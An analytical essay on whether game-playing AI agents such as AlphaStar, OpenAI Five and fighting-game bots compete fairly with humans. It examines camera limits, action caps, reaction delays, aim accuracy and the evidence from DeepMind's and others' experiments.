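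These restrictions apply almost entirely to what the agent knows about its opponent. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, describe the version of the interface that DeepMind later used for research on recorded games, in which the list always contains all of the agent's own units. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents for playing StarCraft II* (2021) presents an agent that works from a screen-like view. It calls AlphaStar's camera "merely a movable rectangle on the map" and counts AlphaStar's constant sight of its own units as superhuman knowledge.

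In the two-base attack, requiring a camera removes only part of the agent's advantage. While its camera is on one fight, the agent no longer receives the health of enemies in the other. It still receives the exact health of each of its own Stalkers there, and it can order a weak one to retreat without moving the camera. A person watching one fight sees the other only as dots on the minimap and perhaps hears an alarm.

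Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged several other differences between the agent and a person, one of which favours the person.

| Task | Human player | Final AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting units off screen | Uses groups assigned to keys in advance | Picks any set of its units, anywhere |
| Aiming at a place off screen | Clicks on the small minimap | Picks a point on a 256 × 256 grid of the map, which is more accurate |
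| Aiming at a place on screen | Clicks with a mouse, which is more accurate | Uses the same 256 × 256 grid |
| Judging when a unit can fire again | Infers it from watching | Reads the exact value |
| Knowing a visible enemy's armour upgrades | Infers or remembers them | Reads them from the list |
| Noticing units hidden behind others | Has to infer or remember them | Finds each one in the list |

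Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar "can't do actions outside of its camera view", but the paper applies that rule only to certain actions. He also began to say that the agent might see some things more precisely than a person, then decided that "different" was the better word. Judging by the exact values in the list, his first description was fair.

The AlphaStar team argued that the agent did not seem to exploit its extra freedom to select and aim, because it had learned from people who lacked that freedom. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods* reports the same impression. To support their argument, the team cited TLO, who wrote that the agent "doesn't always catch everything at the same time" when he attacks in several places. His comment is evidence that the camera divided the agent's attention, but he did not discuss selecting units off screen.

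Learning from people is also a weak safeguard, because the December agents had started from human games too, and reinforcement learning still took them well past human speed in combat. Korzekwa reports that the suspected AlphaStar accounts on the public ladder used no control groups, which are groups of units assigned to a key so that a player can command them off screen. Strong human players almost always use them. The agent either gave most of its orders to units on screen or used its ability to select units anywhere. DeepMind released the replays of its online games, so somebody could find out which by counting the orders given to units outside the camera view.

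### What the ablation measured

In an ablation, Vinyals and colleagues also trained one agent with the camera and one without, and had each play the "elite" bot that comes with the game. The camera agent won 87 per cent of its games and the other agent won 96 per cent, so the camera agent lost about three times as often. Training the imitation agent further on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised its win rate against this bot by the same amount, from 87 to 96 per cent. Under a chess-style rating model, the agent without a camera would win about 78 per cent of games against the agent with one, but this is only a rough guide because StarCraft strategies often beat each other in cycles.

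Both agents had learned only by imitating human games. Their opponent was a bot with hand-written rules, which DeepMind rates at about gold-league level, far below a professional. The AlphaStar team gave no reason for testing the interface this way. They did choose and tune the parts of the neural network based on its performance after imitation learning, which takes much less computing than reinforcement learning. They probably followed the same practice when testing the camera.

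The gap could have been larger after reinforcement learning. An agent trained by imitation learns from players who used a camera, so its training data has no examples of someone controlling three fights at once. It could learn to do this by trial and error, as the December agents apparently did. The elite bot is also a poor opponent for measuring this skill, because an agent can beat it nearly every time without fighting on several fronts.

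The gap may also be smaller, because an agent with a camera has to learn where to look as well as what to do, and some of its losses may come from clumsy camera work that more practice would fix. *Two-Bridge* (2026), which introduces a set of small StarCraft II research tasks, locks the camera on the agent's own units to keep these two skills separate. In DeepMind's January comparison, which did include reinforcement learning, the camera agent started behind and nearly caught up within a week. Neither that comparison nor the ablation involved human opponents, so neither measures the camera's effect against strong players.

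Later work has not filled this gap. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes another agent for the full game. Its designers removed the camera limit to make learning easier. They argued that the agent gained little from its way of acting, because its average APM was 10 per cent below AlphaStar's and its peak APM was 49 per cent below. But an agent that sees two battles at once can win them with fewer orders if they are well chosen, so one with a low action rate could still gain a large advantage from seeing the whole map.

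## What changed when AlphaStar's limits were tightened?

Between the January broadcast and October 2019, DeepMind placed two new limits on AlphaStar, the camera and a much tighter action cap. Vinyals and colleagues describe a "monitoring layer" between the neural network and the game that lets through at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, compared with 50 for the December agents.

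### What the new cap allows

The new cap of 22 actions in five seconds works out to 264 a minute. The old cap allowed 300 over a full minute, so the agent's long-run allowance fell by only 12 per cent, while its five-second allowance fell by more than half. The change mainly limited bursts, since the December agent could briefly act at twice the rate it could sustain over a minute. Under the new cap, the agent cannot exceed a rate of 264 a minute in any five-second stretch, however long it has rested beforehand.

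In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals says that limits over longer windows also applied, to keep the average rate reasonable. The paper's main text gives only the five-second limit. If a longer window holds the average well below 264 actions per minute, an agent can still benefit from acting less before a fight.

The cap also allows an agent to bunch its actions within the five seconds. An agent that acted on every game step would use up its 22 actions in one second and then wait for four. Processing time probably made these bursts slower in live play.

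Camera moves also count toward the cap, as DeepMind explained in October, although the game's own counter leaves them out. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, found that the final Protoss agent moved the camera 323 times in an average game, about a third of its 970 actions. If the proportion were the same in a battle, only about 15 of the 22 actions the cap allows would be orders to units.

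### How fast the agent played

DeepMind measured how fast the final agents acted in their games against people on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking system. The table gives actions per minute (APM) as the game counts them, with effective actions per minute (EPM) in the last column. The 99.9th percentile is the rate that a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | Player | Average APM | 99.9th percentile APM | Maximum APM | Average EPM |
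|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 755 | 183 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 789 | 890 | 174 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 621 | 187 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 907 | 1,814 | 165 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 1,192 | 211 |
| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 | 205 |

The agent's peaks exceed 264 APM because the game counts one agent action as up to three. Twenty-two agent actions in five seconds can register as 66, or 792 APM. The Terran and Protoss maxima are below that figure, but the Zerg maximum is 1,192. Repeated actions probably account for the excess, since Vinyals and colleagues let the agent issue the same action several times and the cap does not count duplicates. Some of these repeats were useful, because Zerg players often repeat one order to produce many units at once. The Zerg agent's highest EPM was 823, also above 792.

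Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar's peak rates were substantially lower than those of humans, and the table supports this. However, the human maxima are partly a product of key repeat. Nobody can tap 70 times a second, the rate needed to reach 4,199 APM, but a held key can repeat that fast. Korzekwa also found that human players tend to reach their peaks outside combat. The AlphaStar team did not separate combat from the rest of the game, so these figures cannot show whether the agent was slower than people in fights, where its speed had drawn complaints in January.

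Excluding ineffective actions also changes the comparison of averages. AlphaStar's average effective actions per minute (EPM) were 3 to 13 per cent higher than its opponents' for every race. About a third of the humans' actions had no effect, compared with 9 to 19 per cent of AlphaStar's. Liu gives an extreme case from one replay, in which the human had 461 APM and AlphaStar had 221, but only 48 of the human's actions were effective, compared with all 221 of AlphaStar's.

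Liu argues that AlphaStar gave its units 58 per cent more orders per minute than its human opponents did. He reached this figure by multiplying each side's EPM by the share of its actions that were not camera moves. The game's counter already leaves out camera moves, so he discounted them twice. Without that step, his Protoss figures are 182 EPM for the agent and 154 for the humans, a modest advantage of 18 per cent, and much of it may come from the agent wasting fewer actions.

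The cap limits how many actions the agent takes but not how accurately it aims them, so its accuracy is harder to dismiss. Vinyals and colleagues concede that this makes agent and human actions hard to compare. Liu describes a game in which a pack of Zerglings, small and fast melee units, attacked AlphaStar's workers. A human player would normally have run. AlphaStar fought back with the workers, pulled each injured one out of the crowd in time, and lost none. The units overlapped on screen, so a person would have struggled to click on the right one. In a similar game with more Zerglings, the agent lost two workers and killed every attacker. Liu thought that AlphaStar would not have chosen such risky defences without its perfect control. One critic chose these examples, so they don't show how often accuracy decided a game, but they do show that the tighter cap left this advantage in place.

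### Ninety games on the public ladder

In July 2019, European players could opt in to matches against AlphaStar, and most did. The agents played under anonymous accounts, and Battle.net chose their opponents and maps. DeepMind tested three versions for each race. The version trained only by imitation played 30 games, a version with 27 days of further training played 60, and the final version, with 44 days, played 30.

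| Final agent | Games won | Match-making rating (MMR) | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

AlphaStar is often said to have ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. That figure is rounded up from its Zerg result and is based on about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

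DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts to avoid recognition, so it could not take the agent's ratings directly from Battle.net. Instead, it estimated them with Blizzard's model, in which a player rated r beats an opponent rated rᵢ with probability of about Φ((r − rᵢ)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The team chose the r that made the agent's results most likely. As a check, it applied the method to TLO's latest 200 matches and got 6,334, while Battle.net's average for him was 6,336.

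The method is sound, but thirty games is a small sample. Blizzard's formula implies a standard error of roughly 130 to 155 points for each rating. The Protoss agent was probably stronger than the Zerg agent, but the results are too uncertain to rank the Terran and Zerg agents. The Zerg agent was also close to the Grandmaster cutoff. Grandmaster holds 200 players, or about the top 0.22 per cent of 90,000, and the Zerg agent's estimated rating put it in the top 0.24 per cent, so it may have been comfortably inside the league or somewhat outside it.

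Anonymity made the test fair, but it also kept opponents on the ladder from studying the agent's habits beforehand. Vinyals and colleagues state that the design does not directly measure how well the agent resists exploitation under repeated play. The 27-day agents' anonymity was compromised after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped that test while their ratings were still rising.

Liu's reading of the 90 final replays suggests that human players would have benefited from preparing counters to AlphaStar, because its play was predictable. The Zerg agent opened in nearly the same way in 93 per cent of its games, with an early second base followed by an attack with Ravagers, a ranged ground unit. The Protoss agent harassed its opponents with the same two units whatever race the opponent played.

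Some opponents found weaknesses without preparation. One beat AlphaStar with a slightly altered "cannon rush", an attack using defensive towers built secretly near the enemy base. Another used Lurkers, which attack while hidden, and AlphaStar marched its army back and forth in front of them for minutes without building a unit that could detect them. In a third game, AlphaStar had a far larger army but lost a race to destroy the other side's buildings first. These losses come from single games, so they probably understate what a determined opponent could do.

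The test also covered only four maps. Blizzard had changed its pool of seven maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used the four that remained from the old pool instead of retraining AlphaStar. The rules allowed this, since human players also select at least four maps. But the ratings don't measure how well AlphaStar would play on an unfamiliar map, which a professional can learn in a few games.

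The ladder test also cannot show how much the tighter limits reduced AlphaStar's strength. No agent with the January cap played on the ladder, and the camera, the number of races and maps, and the league of training opponents also changed between the two versions. The ratings show that AlphaStar could play at about Grandmaster level under the new limits, but evidence about the effect of the cap itself has to come from DeepMind's internal experiments.

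### Looser caps made the agent weaker

DeepMind trained seven agents under action caps that ranged from no actions to no limit. To save computation, it used one map (Kairos Junction), Protoss against Protoss only, and 10 billion training steps. It left out the specialist agents that search for weaknesses, and the learners played half their games against themselves and half against past versions. DeepMind then rated each agent over 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents, including 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as early flying units, and 40 early agents from the full league.

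| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per five seconds | Elo rating | Games the normal-cap agent should win against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | nearly all |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 | 91% |
| 25% | about 5 | 1,419 | 67% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 51% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 68% |
| No limit | unlimited | 1,392 | 70% |

Elo is the rating system used in chess, and zero here is the level of a bot that never acts. The win rates in the last column are calculated with the standard chess formula. The paper prints a slightly different formula, which would bring all of them closer to 50 per cent, but the chess formula fits DeepMind's other results better. It gives the imitation agent, rated 936, an 87 per cent win rate against the game's "elite" bot, rated 603, which matches the rate the team measured.

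An agent capped at 11 actions per five seconds, or 132 a minute, was about as strong as one with the normal cap of 22. Strength fell clearly only at a quarter of the normal cap. At least in this set-up, DeepMind could have made AlphaStar's limit much stricter and settled more of the argument about speed with little loss of strength.

Surprisingly, doubling the cap weakened the agent about as much as cutting it to a quarter. The doubled cap of 44 actions is close to the December agents' 50, so the experiment roughly compares the old cap with the new one, which produced the stronger agent.

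TLO's experience supports the AlphaStar team's suggestion that a fast agent refines its micro instead of learning varied strategies. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits the agent's style was "a little bit degenerate", favouring a single unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that its strategies became more diverse very quickly after the limits were introduced. The December games fit this account, since several agents relied on masses of Stalkers. But TLO worked on the project and was only giving his impression.

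Other explanations fit the ratings equally well. Each agent trained for the same number of steps. If DeepMind counted each of an agent's decisions as a step, the uncapped agent used more steps per game, so it may have been weaker because it played fewer full games and had fewer wins and losses to learn from. DeepMind may also have tuned the rest of the training method around the normal cap, so that any other setting would do worse. The near-tie between 11 and 22 actions counts against this, because such tuning should have made the agent worse at 11 as well.

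The paper also reports a single rating for each cap. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so it measures one trained agent precisely, but a second training run under the same cap might have produced a stronger or weaker agent. A gap of 130 points could therefore be partly luck. Luck is less likely because two separately trained agents with loose limits, including the uncapped one, were weaker by similar amounts.

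Agents can also settle on narrow strategies for reasons other than speed. Tencent's agent in *TStarBot-X* began as a copy of AlphaStar's method, trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. In several attempts, it settled within days on one of two simple early attacks. Its developers attributed this to too little exploration. An agent that finds one good attack has little reason to try anything else.

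DeepMind could have tested its explanation with tools it already had. It tracked which units its agents built during training, and comparing those counts across caps would show whether the fast agents built a narrower range of units. Giving every agent the same number of games, instead of steps, would remove the difference in how much they practised. Longer training would also help, because the best uncapped policy cannot be worse than the best capped one. If the problem is what the agent learns first, the gap should shrink with time. Finally, DeepMind could have tested the agent trained without a limit under the normal cap. If it had relied on micro, it should lose most of its strength, but if it had merely practised too little, it should lose only some.

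### The penalty for leaving human play

AlphaStar's training contained a softer restriction, the penalty for drifting from the imitation stage. Let π be the agent's current policy and π_h the policy it learned from human games. Apart from the bonuses for following human build orders, training pushed the agent to maximise

(expected result of the game) − λ · D(π, π_h),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the price of differing. D is zero when the agent gives every action the same probability as the imitation policy does, and it grows as the two part.

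A cap makes some behaviour impossible, whereas the penalty only discourages unusual behaviour. The agent will therefore depart from human play whenever doing so wins enough games to outweigh the penalty. This makes the penalty a poor safeguard against very strong inhuman tricks, which are the ones it matters most to prevent.

The penalty greatly helped the agent learn. In the simplified set-up, an agent trained without any human data reached an Elo rating of 149, below the game's "very easy" bot at 418. The imitation agent reached 936, and further training by reinforcement learning without the penalty raised this only to 1,020. Adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, a rating at which the agent should beat the one trained without the penalty in about 90 per cent of games. Adding bonuses for following human strategies raised it to 1,540. Like the cap, the penalty cannot improve the best available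 policy, but it kept the agent practising strategies it would otherwise have abandoned through trial and error.

Vinyals and colleagues also credit this human influence with keeping the agent from exploiting its freedom to select and aim off screen. This is plausible, but human players also command off-screen units, through control groups. If the raw interface records such an order only as an order to those units, the imitation policy will treat off-screen orders as normal, and the penalty will hardly discourage them. It would discourage only selections that people rarely make, such as picking three wounded Stalkers out of a distant crowd. DeepMind had agents trained with and without the penalty, and comparing their off-screen selections would have tested the claim directly.

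Liu instead objects that the penalty stops the agent from exploring. The ablation does not support the idea that removing the penalty would produce a more inventive agent, at least within 10 billion steps, since the agents without it were much weaker. But strength against other agents does not measure originality, so he may be right that the penalty narrowed the strategies AlphaStar could discover. Liu also found AlphaStar's tactics dull, but he attributes that to the league training, which taught the agent a best response to one particular mixture of opponents. TLO's praise for the agent's new diversity is compatible with this, because TLO was comparing it with AlphaStar before the limits, while Liu was comparing it with human professionals.

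### TLO's approval

The AlphaStar paper describes the agent's play under these limits as "professional-player approved" and includes a statement from the professional, TLO. He wrote that AlphaStar had excellent and precise control but did not feel superhuman, "certainly not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". He found it better than people in some respects and worse in others, but very fair overall.

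TLO had advised DeepMind on the limits he approved, and he was also an author of the paper, as the team disclosed beside his statement. DeepMind's October announcement mentions his collaboration but later says only that "a professional player" approved the restrictions, which makes the approval sound more independent than it was.

His opinion is still useful evidence. He had lost five games to the December agents, so he could compare the two versions, and he readily listed the new agent's mistakes, such as blowing up its own units with area attacks. But he set a low standard for fairness, since a person could theoretically make almost any single move that AlphaStar made, including rescuing one injured worker from a crowd. He did not address the harder question of whether anyone could make hundreds of such moves without an error.

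DeepMind published praise from two other professionals. MaNa thought the caps and the camera made for compelling games, though he could still spot weaknesses. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer credited AlphaStar with "the reflexes and speed of the best pros" and a style entirely its own. The paper thanks both players for lending the project their expertise. DeepMind could have gotten more independent opinions by asking AlphaStar's hundreds of ladder opponents afterwards whether anything about its play had seemed unfair.

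### What later agents did with the limits

The projects that followed AlphaStar mostly aimed to match it with less computing power. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AlphaStar's three types of agent greatly increased the computation needed for training, and lists three later studies that improved the procedure. The follow-up projects put less emphasis on limiting the agent, and some dropped the limits.

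Tencent's agent played only Zerg, on one map, and without a camera restriction. It averaged 232 APM and peaked at 609. After 57 days of training it played four invited experts, beating two Master players 11–0 and 13–0 and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. Unlike AlphaStar's ladder opponents, each expert played the system many times and knew it was an AI. One Master player's 13 straight losses suggest that a strong amateur could not quickly find a winning trick. But an agent that sees the whole map in detail is harder to surprise, so the result does not apply to an agent limited to a camera view.

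Liu describes another successor, SCC, which beat professional players in June 2020. It used the raw interface and averaged 250 to 400 APM, faster than the final AlphaStar on the ladder. Liu estimated its EPM at about 295, well above AlphaStar's, but this assumes an APM in the middle of that range and that SCC wasted as few actions as AlphaStar. He also inferred from videos that it had no camera. If he is right, SCC's victories were a step back towards the conditions of December 2018.

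SenseTime announced that its agent, DI-star, had reached parity with top professionals in multiple games after five weeks of training, and released it as open source. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang et al. (2023) describe their agent, ROA-Star, as superhuman and stronger than AlphaStar while using a small fraction of the computing power, but they compare it with AlphaStar only in Protoss against Protoss. These claims are hard to interpret unless the agents faced limits like AlphaStar's, for the same reasons that the December victories were.

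Liu instead proposed stricter limits for the next agents. He suggested capping effective actions, for example at 15 in any five seconds, and making the agent execute some actions wrongly, for an accuracy of 95 per cent or less. He wanted the agent to be mechanically weaker than people, so that it would have to win by cleverer tactics. Capping effective actions would stop useful repeated actions from escaping the limit, and an error rate would reduce accuracy, which AlphaStar's cap did not restrict. DeepMind's ablation suggests that a considerably tighter cap might weaken the agent only slightly, but nobody has tested an error rate on an agent as strong as AlphaStar.

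More recent work with language models has avoided the question by taking micro away from the agent. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes *EpicStar*, in which a language model chooses high-level actions such as attacking or defending, and an interface turns each choice into a set of procedures in the game. The model therefore cannot win by clicking faster. The paper tests the system with older OpenAI models against StarCraft II's built-in opponents, mainly at difficulty levels 5 and 6, so the results provide little evidence of how it would play against strong human players.

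*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), a benchmark for the original StarCraft, has language models write bots instead of playing the game themselves. The models had an hour to write a bot in C++, which then played against other bots. The best model's bots won only 7 per cent of their games against three of the strongest bots written by people. Every player in these matches is a program, so there is no human speed on which to base a cap.

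## Does adding a delay give an agent human reactions?

An action cap limits how often an agent can act, but how soon it can respond to an event depends on its reaction delay. DeepMind's David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface, noted in his 2020 thesis that researchers who defend an agent as fair tend to focus on reaction times.

### Where the delay comes from

Much of an agent's delay is a by-product of how it is built. Most agents look at the game only every few frames, so they can't detect an event until the next look. The neural network then needs time to compute an action. If the game and the network run on different machines, data also takes time to travel between them. Designers can add more delay on purpose, for example by queuing each action and passing it to the game a fixed number of steps later.

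A delay that comes from computation shrinks as hardware improves, so an agent that seems suitably slow on one machine may be too fast on a newer one. Counting the delay in game frames avoids this because the delay is then the same on every computer.

### OpenAI Five's extra step

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, or about 33 milliseconds (ms) a frame. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman calculated the agent's average reaction time as of mid-2018. The agent looked at every fourth frame, so it saw an event zero to three frames after it happened, or 1.5 frames on average. It could respond on the following frame, for a total of 2.5 frames, or 82.5 ms.

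That July, OpenAI announced that it had raised the reaction time from 80 to 200 ms. The company did not explain how, but the design of the final system suggests an answer. Berner and colleagues describe an agent whose actions take effect one decision step later than they otherwise would, because the game runs for four more frames while the network processes an observation. The agent therefore responds five to eight frames after an event, or 167 to 267 ms. The average is 6.5 frames (217 ms), four more than Brockman's 2.5.

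The extra step also saved money, because the game could run alongside the network instead of stopping to wait for it at every decision. Berner and colleagues give this as their reason for adding it. They also let the agent choose which of the four frames its action should land on, which would have allowed finer timing. The agent never learned to use this option, and acting at the start of each step worked better.

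OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that the increase in delay changed the agent's play, because the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. The lack of visible change is weak support for that claim. OpenAI reported no match between the faster and slower versions, and it was adding heroes and game mechanics in the same weeks, so observers could not have isolated the effect of the delay. The agent may also have stayed fast enough for the change not to matter. If a person in a fight needs 400 ms to respond, an agent will respond first whether it takes 80 ms or 200 ms.

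Berner and colleagues compare OpenAI Five's reaction time of 217 ms with a typical human visual reaction time of 250 ms, which makes the agent look only slightly faster than a person. They acknowledge that 250 ms comes from controlled experiments and is probably too low for a Dota game. OpenAI Five also received everything its team could see at every step, so its 217 ms applied to any visible event on the map, whereas a human player has to be looking at the right place before the 250 ms can begin.

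### AlphaStar chose when to look

Vinyals and colleagues report two delays for the final AlphaStar. In live games, about 110 ms passed between the game producing an observation and executing the agent's chosen action. This included network latency and the time needed to prepare the observation and run the neural network. The agent also chose how long to wait before each new observation, which averaged 370 ms and could last several seconds.

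The 110 ms delay applied only to live games. AlphaStar trained without it, so against people its orders took effect two or three game steps later than it was used to. This was a handicap, since the agent had no chance to learn to correct for the delay. DeepMind did not measure how much it weakened AlphaStar's play.

The 370 ms average is a poor guide to how quickly the agent responded in a fight. Suppose it waits 200 ms between looks nine times in a row during a battle, then 1,900 ms once when things are quiet. Those ten waits average 370 ms. During the battle, the agent's next look comes 100 ms after an event on average. Adding the 110 ms of latency gives a response time of 210 ms, which is faster than the laboratory figure for people. For an event during the long wait, the average response time is 1,060 ms.

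The average response to an event at a random moment is slower still than the 370 ms suggests. If X is the length of a wait and E stands for an average, the expected time until the next look is

E[X²] / (2 E[X]).

If every wait lasted 370 ms, the average delay between an event and the end of the wait would be 185 ms. The uneven waits in the example raise that average to 536 ms, because an event is more likely to fall inside a long wait than a short one. Including latency, this imaginary agent takes about 650 ms on average to respond, so it looks slow, but it reacts faster than people whenever it is fighting.

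AlphaStar could in principle react faster than that. If it requested a new observation as soon as it finished each decision, and each decision took 110 ms, it would respond between 110 and 220 ms after an event. Its action cap would allow 22 such decisions, or about 2.4 seconds of play, before it had to pause. Whether it played this way is unknown, because DeepMind published the distribution of waits over whole games without separating fights from quiet periods. The average reaction delay that DeepMind cited after the January matches has the same limitation.

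Self-chosen waits resemble human reactions in one way. Vinyals and colleagues point out that an agent that decides in advance when to look next may react late to unexpected events. This may partly explain why AlphaStar missed things when TLO attacked in several places, which he attributed to the camera. But people slow down when a fight gets complicated, while AlphaStar could learn to look more often at those moments.

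### What the 250 milliseconds leave out

In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) give the same 250 ms as the average reaction time to something seen. They add that it varies from person to person and that practice at video games can shorten it. They also say people react somewhat faster to sounds, so professional players of fighting games sometimes listen for a cue instead of watching for it. They treat 200 ms as the fastest plausible human reaction time.

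All of these figures describe someone waiting for a signal. A player in a match has to notice the event, work out what it is and choose a response, often while doing something else. Korzekwa describes playing StarCraft well as a matter of balancing limited attention between many tasks. A fixed delay reproduces none of this. Berner and colleagues state that OpenAI Five's average of 217 ms does not vary with the state of the game, so the agent reacted as quickly when five enemies appeared unexpectedly as when one came into view.

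In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and a player can "tag" an opponent with a shot that sends them back to their base. The researchers timed how long players took to attempt a tag after an opponent first came into view. The 40 human participants, all with experience of first-person games, took 559 ms on average, more than twice the laboratory figure, while the agents took 258 ms.

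Jaderberg and colleagues present the 559 ms as a proxy for reaction time, since it includes the time to aim and to decide whether a shot was worth taking. That arguably makes it useful, because a player in a real match has to do those things too. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in this time between strong and average human players, whereas stronger agents generally responded faster than weaker ones.

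A fixed delay can also leave an agent at a disadvantage, because people often respond to things before they happen. Firoiu and colleagues cite the flash-lag effect, an optical illusion in which people see a moving object ahead of where it is, as a sign that the brain constantly predicts the near future. This is how someone with slow reactions can return a tennis serve. An agent with a human delay but no ability to predict would therefore be worse than a person at responding to predictable events.

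### Learning to act late

Firoiu and colleagues delayed a learning agent's actions by putting each one in a queue of length d, so that the game executed it d decision steps later. The agent could see the queue, so in principle it had all the information it needed. With delays of up to 333 ms, scores fell clearly on five of six Atari games, and results on the sixth, Ms. Pacman, were slightly mixed. Delays of up to 250 ms also made agents learn more slowly and end up weaker in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game.

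Delay makes the game harder for an agent because it must choose each action without knowing what state the game will be in when the action takes effect. A Melee character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or being stunned, and the right move in one may be useless in the next. If the agent treats each combination of current game state and queued actions as a new situation, then with ten possible actions and a queue of six, there are a million situations for every game state.

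The researchers gave the agent a second neural network, P, that predicts how the game will change. It takes the current state and the oldest action in the queue and predicts the next state, then takes that prediction and the next queued action, and so on:

s(t, 0) = s(t), and s(t, i+1) = P(s(t, i), a(t−d+i)).

Here s(t) is the state the agent sees at time t, and a(t−d) is the action about to take effect. After d rounds of prediction, the agent has an estimate of the state in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses the action for that state. P learns by comparing each prediction with what happened in the game. The training procedure also credits an action only with rewards that arrive after it takes effect.

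Three agents, with full, partial and no prediction, played against each other in a population, and the one with full prediction won by a wide margin. Against the game's own computer opponent, which is mostly deterministic and easy to exploit, prediction was slightly worse than none because the extra network slowed down training. The researchers then arranged games against Professor Pro, at the time the top player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world. The reaction times below are calculated from their formula for delay and skipped frames.

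| Average reaction time | Prediction | Days of training | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | None | 7 | 0–6 |
| 208 ms | Full | 3 | 3–5 |
| 242 ms | Full | 10 | 2–5 |

These are few games against a single opponent. If the two 208 ms agents had been equally good, the predictive one would have taken all three wins about 15 per cent of the time, so the games among agents are better evidence that prediction helps. The comparison with earlier work is more informative. Agents without a delay had already surpassed professionals at Melee in 2017, and a human-scale delay was enough to turn that into a narrow loss. Reflexes mattered a great deal in this game, which Firoiu and colleagues describe as faster than Dota 2 or StarCraft II. That may be part of why OpenAI noticed no change when it slowed its own agent.

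An agent with a perfect model of the game could predict what happened during a delay, so the delay would hurt it only when something unforeseeable happened, chiefly a choice by its opponent. The delay would then work much as human reaction time does, slowing responses to surprises and leaving other actions unaffected. Firoiu and colleagues' model was well short of perfect, and it treated the opponent as part of the environment instead of reasoning about what they might do.

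The delayed agent kept its other physical advantages. It made 30 decisions a second, or 1,800 a minute, while the researchers estimated that top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute. Queuing actions delays them but doesn't reduce their number, so an agent can have human reaction times and an inhuman action rate. At a reaction time of about 308 ms, the agent also had to predict so many steps ahead that it could no longer keep up with the game, so it could not play people.

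### One delay, three results

Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), of the South Korean game company NCSOFT, matched their agents to professionals more directly. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents for one-on-one duels in the online game Blade & Soul. They delayed the agents' decisions by 230 ms on average, which they give as the average reaction time of the game's professional players. The agents and the professionals also used the same type of character with the same skills.

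The team trained three agents with different styles by adjusting their rewards. The aggressive agent received a larger penalty for each moment the match went on and for keeping its distance. The defensive agent received neither penalty, and its reward gave more weight to its own health than to damage to its opponent. The team tested all three against five professionals and played 1,000 games between each of them and a baseline agent trained by ordinary self-play.

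| Style | Won–lost against professionals | Games won against the baseline agent | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11–1 (92%) | 59.5% | 67 seconds |
| Balanced | 5–7 (42%) | 63.8% | 92 seconds |
| Defensive | 5–5 (50%) | 63.2% | 180 seconds |

All three agents had the same delay, but only the aggressive one dominated its human opponents. The professionals said afterwards that people often need a break between fights and that this agent gave them none. The games against the baseline program, which never needs to rest, support this explanation. The aggressive agent was, if anything, the weakest of the three in those games, so it probably was not simply the best player.

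Twelve games is a small sample, but if style made no difference, a record at least this lopsided would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Another possible explanation is that the professionals had never faced an opponent who attacked without pause and would have adapted with practice. Either way, equal average reaction times did not make the contest equal, because the delay imposed only one human limit and the agent could still win by exceeding another.

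The Blade & Soul agents also show that one program can have several reaction times. Every tenth of a second they chose whether to use a skill, but they kept to each direction of movement for a full second. Oh and colleagues imposed the one-second rule because moving for only a tenth of a second has almost no effect, which made it hard for the agents to learn what moving was good for. One second worked better than the shorter periods the researchers tried, even though it made movement less responsive. Coarser control helped the agents learn, as it did with AlphaStar's action cap.

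### Aim as a separate advantage

An agent can react at human speed and still win by being more accurate. In the Capture the Flag study, people hit with 48 per cent of their tagging attempts and agents with 80 per cent, so a person needed about 2.1 attempts per hit and an agent 1.25. The gap in speed is wider for successful tags, at 233 ms for agents and 627 ms for people, probably in part because missing takes time.

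The agents were at a disadvantage at long range because they saw the game as an image of 84 by 84 pixels, far coarser than what a person sees, and could turn only by a few fixed amounts. Tags from more than five map units away made up 17 per cent of the human players' total but only 0.5 per cent of the agents'. The agents' precision helped them at close range, where most of the tagging happened.

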